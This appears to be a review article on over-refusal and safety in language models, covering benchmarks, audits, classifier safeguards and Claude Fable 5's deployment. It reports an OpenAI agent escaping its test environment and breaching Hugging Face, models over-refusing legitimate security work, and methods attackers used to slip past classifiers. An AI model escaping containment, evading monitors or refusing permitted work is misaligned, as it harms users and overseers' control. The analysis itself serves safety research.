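The model earns a reward for being helpful on harmless prompts. Kim and Kumar call this an adversarial problem, but no attacker searches for inputs during training, so it isn't adversarial training in the sense used here.

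Applying the sum of the two rewards to the whole text made the reasoning more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and made the answers to those prompts less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the text fixed this. The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, is an average of four training runs.

Kim and Kumar measured safety under two attacks (optimised strings and rewriting by a second model) and compliance on three sets of harmless prompts. They combined the safety rate $s$ and the compliance rate $c$ into one score, $\sqrt{(s^2+c^2)/2}$. SEAR scored 0.930, and a model rewarded only for its answer scored 0.892. When the reasoning had to begin with harmful text, SEAR's answers had an average safety score of 0.901 on one set of requests, compared with 0.869 for the other model.

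The combined score doesn't reliably show whether both measures improved. A model that refuses everything ($s = 1$, $c = 0$) scores 0.71, slightly more than one that achieves 70% on both. Still, Kim and Kumar tested under attack, and the result suggests that reasoning can help if training rewards more than the final answer. A developer would have to hide the reasoning from users, since it may contain the harmful material that the answer leaves out.

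### Judging the answer instead of the request

The methods above mostly still have the model choose between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards a model according to what its answer contains. The penalty for an unsafe answer grows with the severity of the harm, and the model earns a reward for helping directly or offering a safe alternative. The method fine-tunes the model on examples that reason about the safety policy, then applies reinforcement learning.

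This is most useful when the user's intention is unclear. In the earlier example of the nurse and the poisoner, a model can say which medicines are dangerous together and what symptoms to watch for, but leave out how to give someone a fatal dose. It doesn't need to work out who is asking. Training towards a fixed refusal, which left DAT with one stock sentence for almost every harmful request, doesn't train a model to write such an answer.

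OpenAI reports safer and much more helpful answers to prompts that have both harmless and harmful uses, and less severe remaining failures. It found these improvements in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier model o3. The controlled experiments are better evidence of what caused the improvements, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in much besides their safety training. Gains on ambiguous requests don't establish that a model resists an optimised attack.

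Safe completions, which answer a request but leave out dangerous details, make over-refusal harder to measure. Such a reply may be the best answer to an ambiguous request but unhelpful when the request is plainly harmless, and a test that counts only refusals treats both cases as compliance. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps the decision to refuse but steers the reply towards explanation and constructive alternatives.

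## Benchmarks and audits that compare many models

Most experiments so far compared versions of the same model. Audits of many finished models can show whether those that refuse more harmless requests also give fewer harmful answers. XSTest's 250 safe prompts are too few for this, and recent models answer nearly all of them. Researchers therefore generate thousands of harmless prompts that sound harmful, which makes it harder to check that each one is harmless.

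### How OR-Bench and PHTest generate prompts

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, built their test set in three steps:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
2. The same model rewrote each one as five prompts that should be harmless but still likely to trigger a refusal.
3. Three other models judged the new prompts, and the researchers kept those that at least two considered safe.

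A model without safety moderation answered each flagged prompt, and the prompt stayed in the set if the judges considered the answer safe. This process produced 80,000 prompts. About 1,000 of them, each of which at least three leading models had refused, form a hard subset. A separate set of 600 harmful prompts is used to identify models that answer everything.

PHTest comes from An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*. Their method starts from an open model $\pi$ and writes a prompt $q$ one token at a time to maximise

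$$\log \pi(q \mid \text{context}) + \beta \log \pi(\text{refusal} \mid q).$$

The first term favours text a user might write, and the second favours prompts the model is likely to refuse. When $\beta$ is small, the model tends to answer the prompts, and when it is large, the prompts are often harmful. Values in between work because the model is usually less likely to refuse a harmless look-alike than a harmful prompt.

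GPT-4 then removed incoherent prompts. The researchers labelled the rest by hand, discarded the harmful ones, and kept 2,069 harmless and 1,191 controversial prompts. A prompt is controversial if its harmfulness depends on a disputed definition, or if there is a real chance the user means harm. An and colleagues argue that refusing a harmless prompt is an error, while refusing a controversial one may be the developer's choice.

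### Why people dispute the labels

Cui and colleagues compared their three-model vote with expert labels. The vote accepted 96% of the safe prompts but also 16% of the harmful ones. If 100 out of 1,000 rewritten prompts are harmful, the vote keeps 864 safe prompts and 16 harmful ones, so 1.8% of the accepted prompts are harmful. (They put the true figure lower, as fewer than 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful.)

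An error rate of 1.8% is small for the full set, but it would amount to about 1,450 prompts, more than the hard subset contains. Models are also more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so selecting prompts that several models refused concentrates the labelling errors in the hard subset.

In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 volunteers to rate a sample of the prompts. On average, 53% of the volunteers considered a prompt from the hard subset harmful, compared with 17% for a safe XSTest prompt. Nearly all of them objected to a question about how to express controversial opinions online without being detected. They split evenly on a question about how to make a convincing replica of a university degree as a prop, which could also be used for fraud.

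Some of these ratings may be mistakes. Cui and colleagues found that ordinary workers labelled prompts less accurately than the three models did, because some prompts require specialist knowledge. But even an expert would have to guess the user's intention to rate the question about the replica degree.

The choice of labels greatly affects the results. The volunteers judged that Llama-3.1-8B had refused the hard prompts about 58% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues counted only refusals of prompts that most volunteers considered harmless, the over-refusal rate was 13.4%.

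### Results for models from 2026

The original scores are out of date. In 2024, Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of OR-Bench's hard prompts and GPT-4o refused 6.7%. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran the same test sets in August 2026 on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused, counting a reply as a refusal only if two judge models agreed. For Opus 5, the figure after the plus sign is the percentage of prompts blocked by a separate safety classifier.

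| Model | XSTest, safe | PHTest, harmless | PHTest, controversial | OR-Bench, hard | HarmBench, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 + 1.2 | 1.5 + 3.3 | 3.0 + 12.4 | 6.2 + 17.4 | 59.7 + 34.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 20.1 | 32.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 9.9 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 25.9 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 19.3 | 91.6 |
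| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 82.2 |

XSTest barely distinguishes these models any more. All six refused controversial PHTest prompts roughly three to four times as often as harmless ones, so mixing the two in one test set would overstate over-refusal.

The models that refused more harmless prompts also tended to refuse more harmful ones. In the table, including the blocks for Opus 5, the rank correlation between OR-Bench's hard prompts and HarmBench is 0.89, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in exactly the same order. Cui and colleagues found the same correlation in 2024 between refusals of safe and harmful prompts across 32 models.

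Harmful prompts mislabelled as safe could produce some of this correlation, because a cautious model would refuse them too. They probably don't explain all of it, since the correlation is 0.94 on PHTest's hand-labelled harmless prompts. But six models from three companies are a very small sample, and the table leaves out the less frequent blocks on the other models.

### An audit of 21 open models

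Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found a different pattern in May 2026. They collected more than 7.1 million answers from 21 open-weight models to prompts from four test sets: OR-Bench, XSTest, ToxiGen (hateful and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups) and BOLD (harmless text about people, derived from Wikipedia). Two judge models labelled each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. These are some of the results on the full OR-Bench set, according to the main judge, Llama-3.3-70B:

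| Model | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |

Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B seem to be at opposite ends of a trade-off between avoiding unsafe answers and answering harmless prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused many harmless prompts and still gave many unsafe answers.

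Across the 21 models, the correlation between the rates of over-refusal and unsafe answers was $-0.032$ ($p = 0.89$). It would be clearly negative if over-refusal made models safer. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about its vulnerability.

That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of about $-0.38$. With so few models, this could be chance ($p \approx 0.09$), but it is also compatible with a moderate trade-off.

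The contrast with the correlation of 0.89 probably has several causes. Cui and colleagues used the hard subset, with its disputed labels, while Al Hasan and Biswas used all 80,000 prompts. The measures of safety also differ, which matters because a weak model can fail to refuse a harmful request and still write nothing harmful.

### A trade-off within each model but not across models

A model's error rates depend on how cautious it is and how well it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The earlier threshold example, in which harmless prompts have an average harm score of 0, can show both effects. The gap is the difference between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts. Each entry in the last two columns gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful prompts answered.

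| Model | Gap | Threshold | Errors as released | Errors with the threshold lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2.3% / 2.3% | 15.9% / 0.1% |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.3% / 15.9% | 15.9% / 2.3% |
| C | 3 | 1 | 15.9% / 2.3% | 50% / 0.1% |
| D | 2 | 1 | 15.9% / 15.9% | 50% / 2.3% |

Within each model, lowering the threshold again reduces one error and increases the other. Across the four models as released, however, the correlation between the two errors is exactly zero. B and C separate prompts equally well and differ only in caution, so comparing them shows the trade-off. A makes fewer errors of both kinds than D because its gap is wider, and this difference in ability offsets the trade-off between B and C in the correlation. Lowering all four thresholds leaves the correlation at zero.

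Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured the two properties separately in 13 models. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, $F$ is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big].$$

Here $d'$ is the gap, and a lower $c$ means that the model refuses more readily. The gap varied greatly between models but changed little with the system prompt. All 13 models refused more readily with a system prompt to prioritise refusing than with one to prioritise answering. The average $c$ was 0.553 with the answering prompt and 0.302 with the refusing prompt. For a model with a gap of 2.4, that difference would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%.

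This is good evidence for a trade-off within models, although the three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each. But the evidence concerns system prompts, and training could also change the gap.

Models also differ in how much over-refusal accompanies a gain in safety. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for safe and helpful answers, GPT-3.5-turbo refused about 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones. For Mistral-large, the increases were about 20% and 10%.

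In *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), the refusal rate was also a poor guide to how well a model separates risky requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* tested 19 models on sets of three biology requests that describe the same task but involve targets with different levels of risk. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference between its refusal rates for risky and harmless targets, at 78.7 percentage points, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate.

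### Uneven refusals across demographic groups

An overall refusal rate can also hide large differences between topics. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless statements overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. When someone wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B refused to respond and warned against discrimination.

The test set contains different proportions of hateful statements about each group, so a model's overall refusal rates can differ between groups even if it treats them the same. Suppose a model refuses 80% of hateful statements and 10% of harmless ones, whatever the group. Its overall refusal rate is 52% for a group with 60% hateful statements and 38% for one with 40%. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by calculating every group's rate with the same mix of hateful and harmless statements. In this example, an even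 mix gives 45% for both groups. For Llama-3-8B, the correction changed no group's rate by more than 1.16 percentage points.

They also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, but the evidence for this is weak. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of hateful prompts about mental disability, compared with 2.6% to 5.7% for the other groups. No other model showed such a clear disadvantage for disability. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate for disability, at 0.05%, and its highest for prompts about Jewish people, at 0.59%.

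### Where judge models disagree

The two judges in the audit agreed closely on over-refusal (correlation 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (0.356). For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, they put over-refusal at 8.61% and 8.71%, but harmful compliance at 0.11% and 1.12%. They disagreed mostly on answers that carried a disclaimer or gave only indirect help. When unsafe answers are this rare, a few borderline cases can multiply the rate. Random judging errors also tend to weaken correlations, so they may have hidden part of a trade-off between over-refusal and harmful compliance.

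A check by one of the researchers doesn't settle which judge is better. The reported labels matched one judge in 47 of 50 disagreements and the other in 41, but these counts can't both be right because a label can match only one judge in each disagreement.

Other studies found similar problems with judges. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three additional judges agreed with the main one on 94% to 95% of refusal labels but only 85% to 91% of harmful-compliance labels. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that judges disagree most on unclear answers from weaker models, which makes poor writing hard to distinguish from partly unsafe behaviour. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognised violent content better than unsafe financial advice.

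### Low error rates without an attack

Despite these problems, the audit shows that a model can have low rates of both errors on these tests. Qwen-2.5-7B did, and so did the larger Qwen-2.5-32B, which refused only 0.17% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and gave no unsafe answers to its 655 harmful ones.

The audit used no prompts optimised to break the model. It reported a figure of 0.16% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but optimised strings and rewritten requests often succeeded against this model in the tests by Paulus and colleagues.

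The audit also cannot show what adversarial training did to any of the models, because it has no versions of the same model with and without it. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that post-training shapes refusals more than a model's size or design does, since models from the same family behave alike. But over-refusal on OR-Bench ranged from 0.26% to 11.12% among the Llama models, and the differences between families were not statistically significant.

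Running the same prompts on a model before and after applying a defence shows the defence's effect more clearly. An and colleagues did this with PHTest and found that circuit breakers and one protective prompt considerably increased false refusals, while another protective prompt left them about the same.

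## Evidence from deployed systems

Chat assistants usually have several safeguards. The model is trained to refuse some requests, and safety classifiers may block others, so a blocked request doesn't show that adversarial training caused the block. When Jordan tested Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench's hard prompts, a classifier accounted for almost three-quarters of the blocks. Attributing every block to the model's training would have overstated the model's over-refusal almost fourfold.

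Much of the published detail comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting its safeguards well but has also released some unflattering figures.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to protect a chat model against universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field, such as chemical weapons. One classifier screens the prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token and stops it once the score passes a threshold.

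The training data come from a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the classifiers should allow and block. It allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes harmful and harmless requests for each category, along with answers.
2. Automated rewriting translates and paraphrases these texts and disguises some of them with known jailbreak techniques.
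3. A language model writes further attacks from descriptions of such techniques.
4. The developers fine-tune the classifiers on the results, together with a large pool of harmless text.

This resembles adversarial training, but the attacks in step 3 are not optimised against the classifiers' current weights. The harmless categories, like the harmless look-alikes in earlier experiments, help limit over-refusal, and Sharma and colleagues call them essential for this.

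In a test of a prototype, 405 people were invited to attack it, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave, although nine contained answers to more than six.

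The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The red-team result therefore shows that a very strict filter is hard to get past, but it doesn't show whether a filter lenient enough for normal use would be.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each safeguard contributed, using a sample of the red team's prompts. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for one with trained refusals. Adding the prompt classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Most of the protection in this test came from the classifiers. The rate was low even without safeguards, probably because many attackers had changed the question's meaning to get it past the filter, so the answer no longer contained what the graders were looking for.

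A later version used smaller classifiers and many more harmless categories. The developers chose its thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms within fixed limits, including an increase of at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench. This makes over-refusal a constraint, whereas the retain term in adversarial training makes it one part of a weighted sum.

In automated tests on chemical weapons, the system blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, with a more noticeable rise on questions about chemistry. Running the system took 23.7% more computation. The improved method wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic when it used the broader constitution from the red-team exercise. The thousands of hours of human red-teaming were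 done on an earlier version, not on the improved one with the low refusal rate.

### The successor system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces scattered through harmless text, or have the model write its answer in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt. Such tricks also make the model perform worse. Two attacks that split up the request and used a simpler disguise for the answer that didn't depend on the prompt lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

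The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to evade but took 50% more computation. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues used a classifier that needs little computation to screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage then adds some computation but doesn't block the user.

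The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, which computes a harm score from hidden states the chat model already produces. For a model with 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

A classifier that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens in training. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is −3.25. That corresponds to a 4% probability of harm, while the single token on its own would have given more than 99.9%. They also weight the loss at each token $t$ by

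$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. The formula puts the most weight on the tokens with the highest scores, much as WARDEN does with the hardest training examples. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets almost all the weight, so training corrects it strongly. In a harmful exchange, the harmless opening gets very little, so the probe doesn't learn to treat ordinary openings as suspicious.

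The table compares the four systems. A high-risk failure is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computation, relative to the old system | High-risk failures found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
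| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and well supported. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because failures are rare. At the old system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and at most one about 12% of the time. The models and questions also varied between exercises. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found some for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

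Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier paper's 0.38%. But their own version of the old system refused only 0.073% of requests, so the new design accounts for little of that drop. The final rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", where classifiers score requests without affecting users. It includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, so the share of harmless requests flagged can't be much higher than 0.05%. Errors may still be concentrated in some subjects, since the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

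### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can block many more harmless ones. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 requests, it will flag 0.95 harmful ones on average and about 50 harmless ones, or about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one. In general, if $h$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $t$ the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it flags, the ratio is

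$$\frac{(1-h)\,f}{h\,t}.$$

| Harmful requests | Harmless requests flagged | Harmless blocks per harmful block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 53 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 5.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 5.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 |

Catching every harmful request would lower the first ratio only from 53 to 50. Reducing false alarms would lower it far more, as would applying the filter only where harmful requests are more common. A ratio of 53 may be acceptable if the one harmful request could lead to mass deaths and each false alarm delays a user by a minute.

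A low average rate can still mean a high rate for some users. If a filter blocks 0.05% of all requests, and all the blocked requests are about biology, which makes up 1% of traffic, then it blocks 5% of biology requests. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per request or per session. With a 0.5% chance of a false alarm on each request, a session of ten independent requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one.

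### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strict classifiers. Mythos 5, which was for selected organisations, had some of those classifiers removed. If a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

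This fallback affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

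Falling back to an older model makes over-refusal harder to measure. A test that counts refusals would record the older model's answer as compliance, even though the user didn't get the model they had chosen. The difference may be slight for an everyday health question, but it can determine whether a long programming task succeeds.

Examples of flagged requests soon spread online, and the filters "appear quite sensitive", according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a commentary on the launch. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the same problem kept several independent organisations from fully testing Fable 5. The fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, was 100%. The article adds that scores measured with the classifiers on can become outdated, because Anthropic can retune the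 classifiers at any time.

Another dispute concerned safeguards that users couldn't see. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had covertly limited the use of Fable 5 for AI research and reversed the policy a day after launch, following a backlash from researchers and developers. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic apologised and explained that hidden safeguards could be narrower, with very few false positives. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

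The explanation is plausible. Attackers who are notified after each block learn which attempts failed, and the developer can compensate by blocking a wider range of requests. The filter here is stricter for everyone else because the developer expects attackers to adapt.

### A new attack and a stricter filter

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both models after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique had led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one, which weaker models could also do.

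Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This resembles one round of adversarial training applied to the classifier, and the additional blocks came from the classifier rather than the chat model.

Anthropic also described the deliberate "safety margin" in its cybersecurity classifiers. They block requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only other harmless or borderline requests. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In the earlier threshold example, adding a margin means lowering the threshold in advance by about as much as an attacker is likely to lower the harm score.

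One small benchmark shows how much such a change can matter. The blog rentierdigital describes a rerun of the coding suite BridgeBench on the day after Fable 5 returned. The debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and the refactoring score from 73.6 to 38.4. Of the 12 debugging tasks, 9 went to Opus 4.8 partway through and scored zero because the model under test had not completed them. The scores therefore reflect how often the filter intervened and are a poor measure of the quality of the answers users received. With only 12 tasks, the true share of similar tasks rerouted could plausibly be between about 43% and 95%. This is clear evidence of a serious problem with debugging, but it doesn't give a rerouting rate for coding in general.

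### Narrowing the filters

In August, Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch so that it could release the model for other uses without waiting for a more precise classifier. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. Biology-related fallbacks to another model dropped by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork benefited most, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model.

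The change shows that much of the original over-blocking was avoidable. It supports the earlier experiments in which harmless examples close to the harmful ones reduced over-refusal. But we can't tell from the 85% figure how much of the improvement came from better separation of harmful and harmless requests rather than a looser threshold. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but we would need the share of harmful requests caught before and after the change to distinguish these explanations.

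Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version of the model, uses "false positive" for blocked requests that the classifier is not intended to block. A virologist's legitimate question about a dangerous pathogen is among the requests it is meant to block, so blocking it doesn't count as a false positive, though it might count as over-refusal under the broader definition of that term.

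By this narrower measure, Fable 5.1's classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. Opus 5 also starts with a probe that checks the model's internal activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second check, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes. Cunningham and colleagues had tested the same basic design.

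Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes two mechanisms that single-prompt benchmarks would miss. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. After a switch, the conversation stays with the older model unless the user changes it back, and the original request can then trigger the classifiers again. Blocks within a session are therefore not independent, and one false alarm can affect many later answers.

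Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of the safeguards and provides some of the best evidence of how much a deployed filter reduces performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports from Anthropic's published results that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks carried out by typing computer commands. The post attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on unrelated tasks. It also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests drew its answer from the fallback model. A fallback can thus be a weak point in the defence, though an answer from a less capable model is also likely to be less dangerous.

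The basic arrangement was still in place in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version and an application process for vetted organisations that want access to the other. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Filter quality now affects whether the public gets a new model, as well as which requests the model will answer.

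### Filters that get in the way of defenders

A security analyst investigating a break-in has to work out how malicious code operates, and asking a language model for help with this can look much like an attacker's request. David Bianco of Cisco Talos, a security research group, uses the term "safety penalty" for the delays that refusals cause. Antipov (2026) summarises his argument in Russian in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* ("AI refused to investigate an incident").

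The main example is from July 2026, when an autonomous OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during an internal test of hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had switched off its usual classifiers for the test. When Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack with AI, Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit almost the same as using one. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a model they ran on their own servers.

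Bianco sees a dangerous asymmetry in this. An attacker can choose a local model with few restrictions, while a company's security team often depends on a cloud provider's policy. He advises security teams to arrange a backup model they control and to measure how often AI refuses legitimate requests in their daily work.

The case shows that filters can block urgent defensive work and that the consequences can be more serious than a user's annoyance. It can't show how often this happens, or whether the refusals came from the classifiers or from the models' training. Complaints in general can't show how common wrongful blocks are either, because people report surprising blocks and rarely report ordinary successes. A hundred public complaints could come from 10,000 wrongly blocked sessions in which 1% of users complained, or from 1,000 in which 10% did. Measurements like those Bianco recommends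 would establish the rate for one organisation if someone also checked which blocked requests were legitimate.

### Refusals by the models themselves

Without the classifiers, recent models seem to refuse few harmless requests. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports very low over-refusal rates on topics related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Jordan likewise found that Opus 5 itself refused very few of the harmless prompts in XSTest and PHTest.

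These low rates don't show that adversarial training has stopped causing over-refusal. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, but that description fits ordinary safety tuning as well as adversarial training. The classifiers may also let a developer make the model itself less cautious, because they provide a second line of defence. Isolating the effect of adversarial training would require comparing versions of the same model with and without it, as the controlled experiments do.

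### Adversarial training against prompt injection

Developers have been more open about using adversarial training for another purpose, making AI agents resist prompt injections they may encounter in emails or on web pages. An agent should ignore the injection and carry on with the user's task, so refusing everything would not solve the problem.

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes automated attacks that run continuously against successive versions of Gemini and adapt to their defences. Google fine-tuned Gemini on successful injections, paired with responses that followed the user's original request. It reported that attacks succeeded less often, with no significant loss of performance on ordinary tasks, but cautioned that no model is completely immune.

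OpenAI took a similar approach with the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning to write injections, which it tests on a simulated agent. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that worked and released the new version to users. This method is close to the two-model games described earlier. OpenAI still expects that prompt injection, like fraud, will probably never be fully solved.

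Both cases show that adversarial training is practical for widely used products, and Google's suggests that it need not make a model noticeably less capable. General performance scores could still miss the equivalent of over-refusal in an agent. For example, an agent that has learned to distrust all instructions in emails would wrongly ignore those in a colleague's email, even if the user asked it to follow them. A suitable test would pair hidden malicious instructions with similar ones that the user wants the agent to follow, as XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones.
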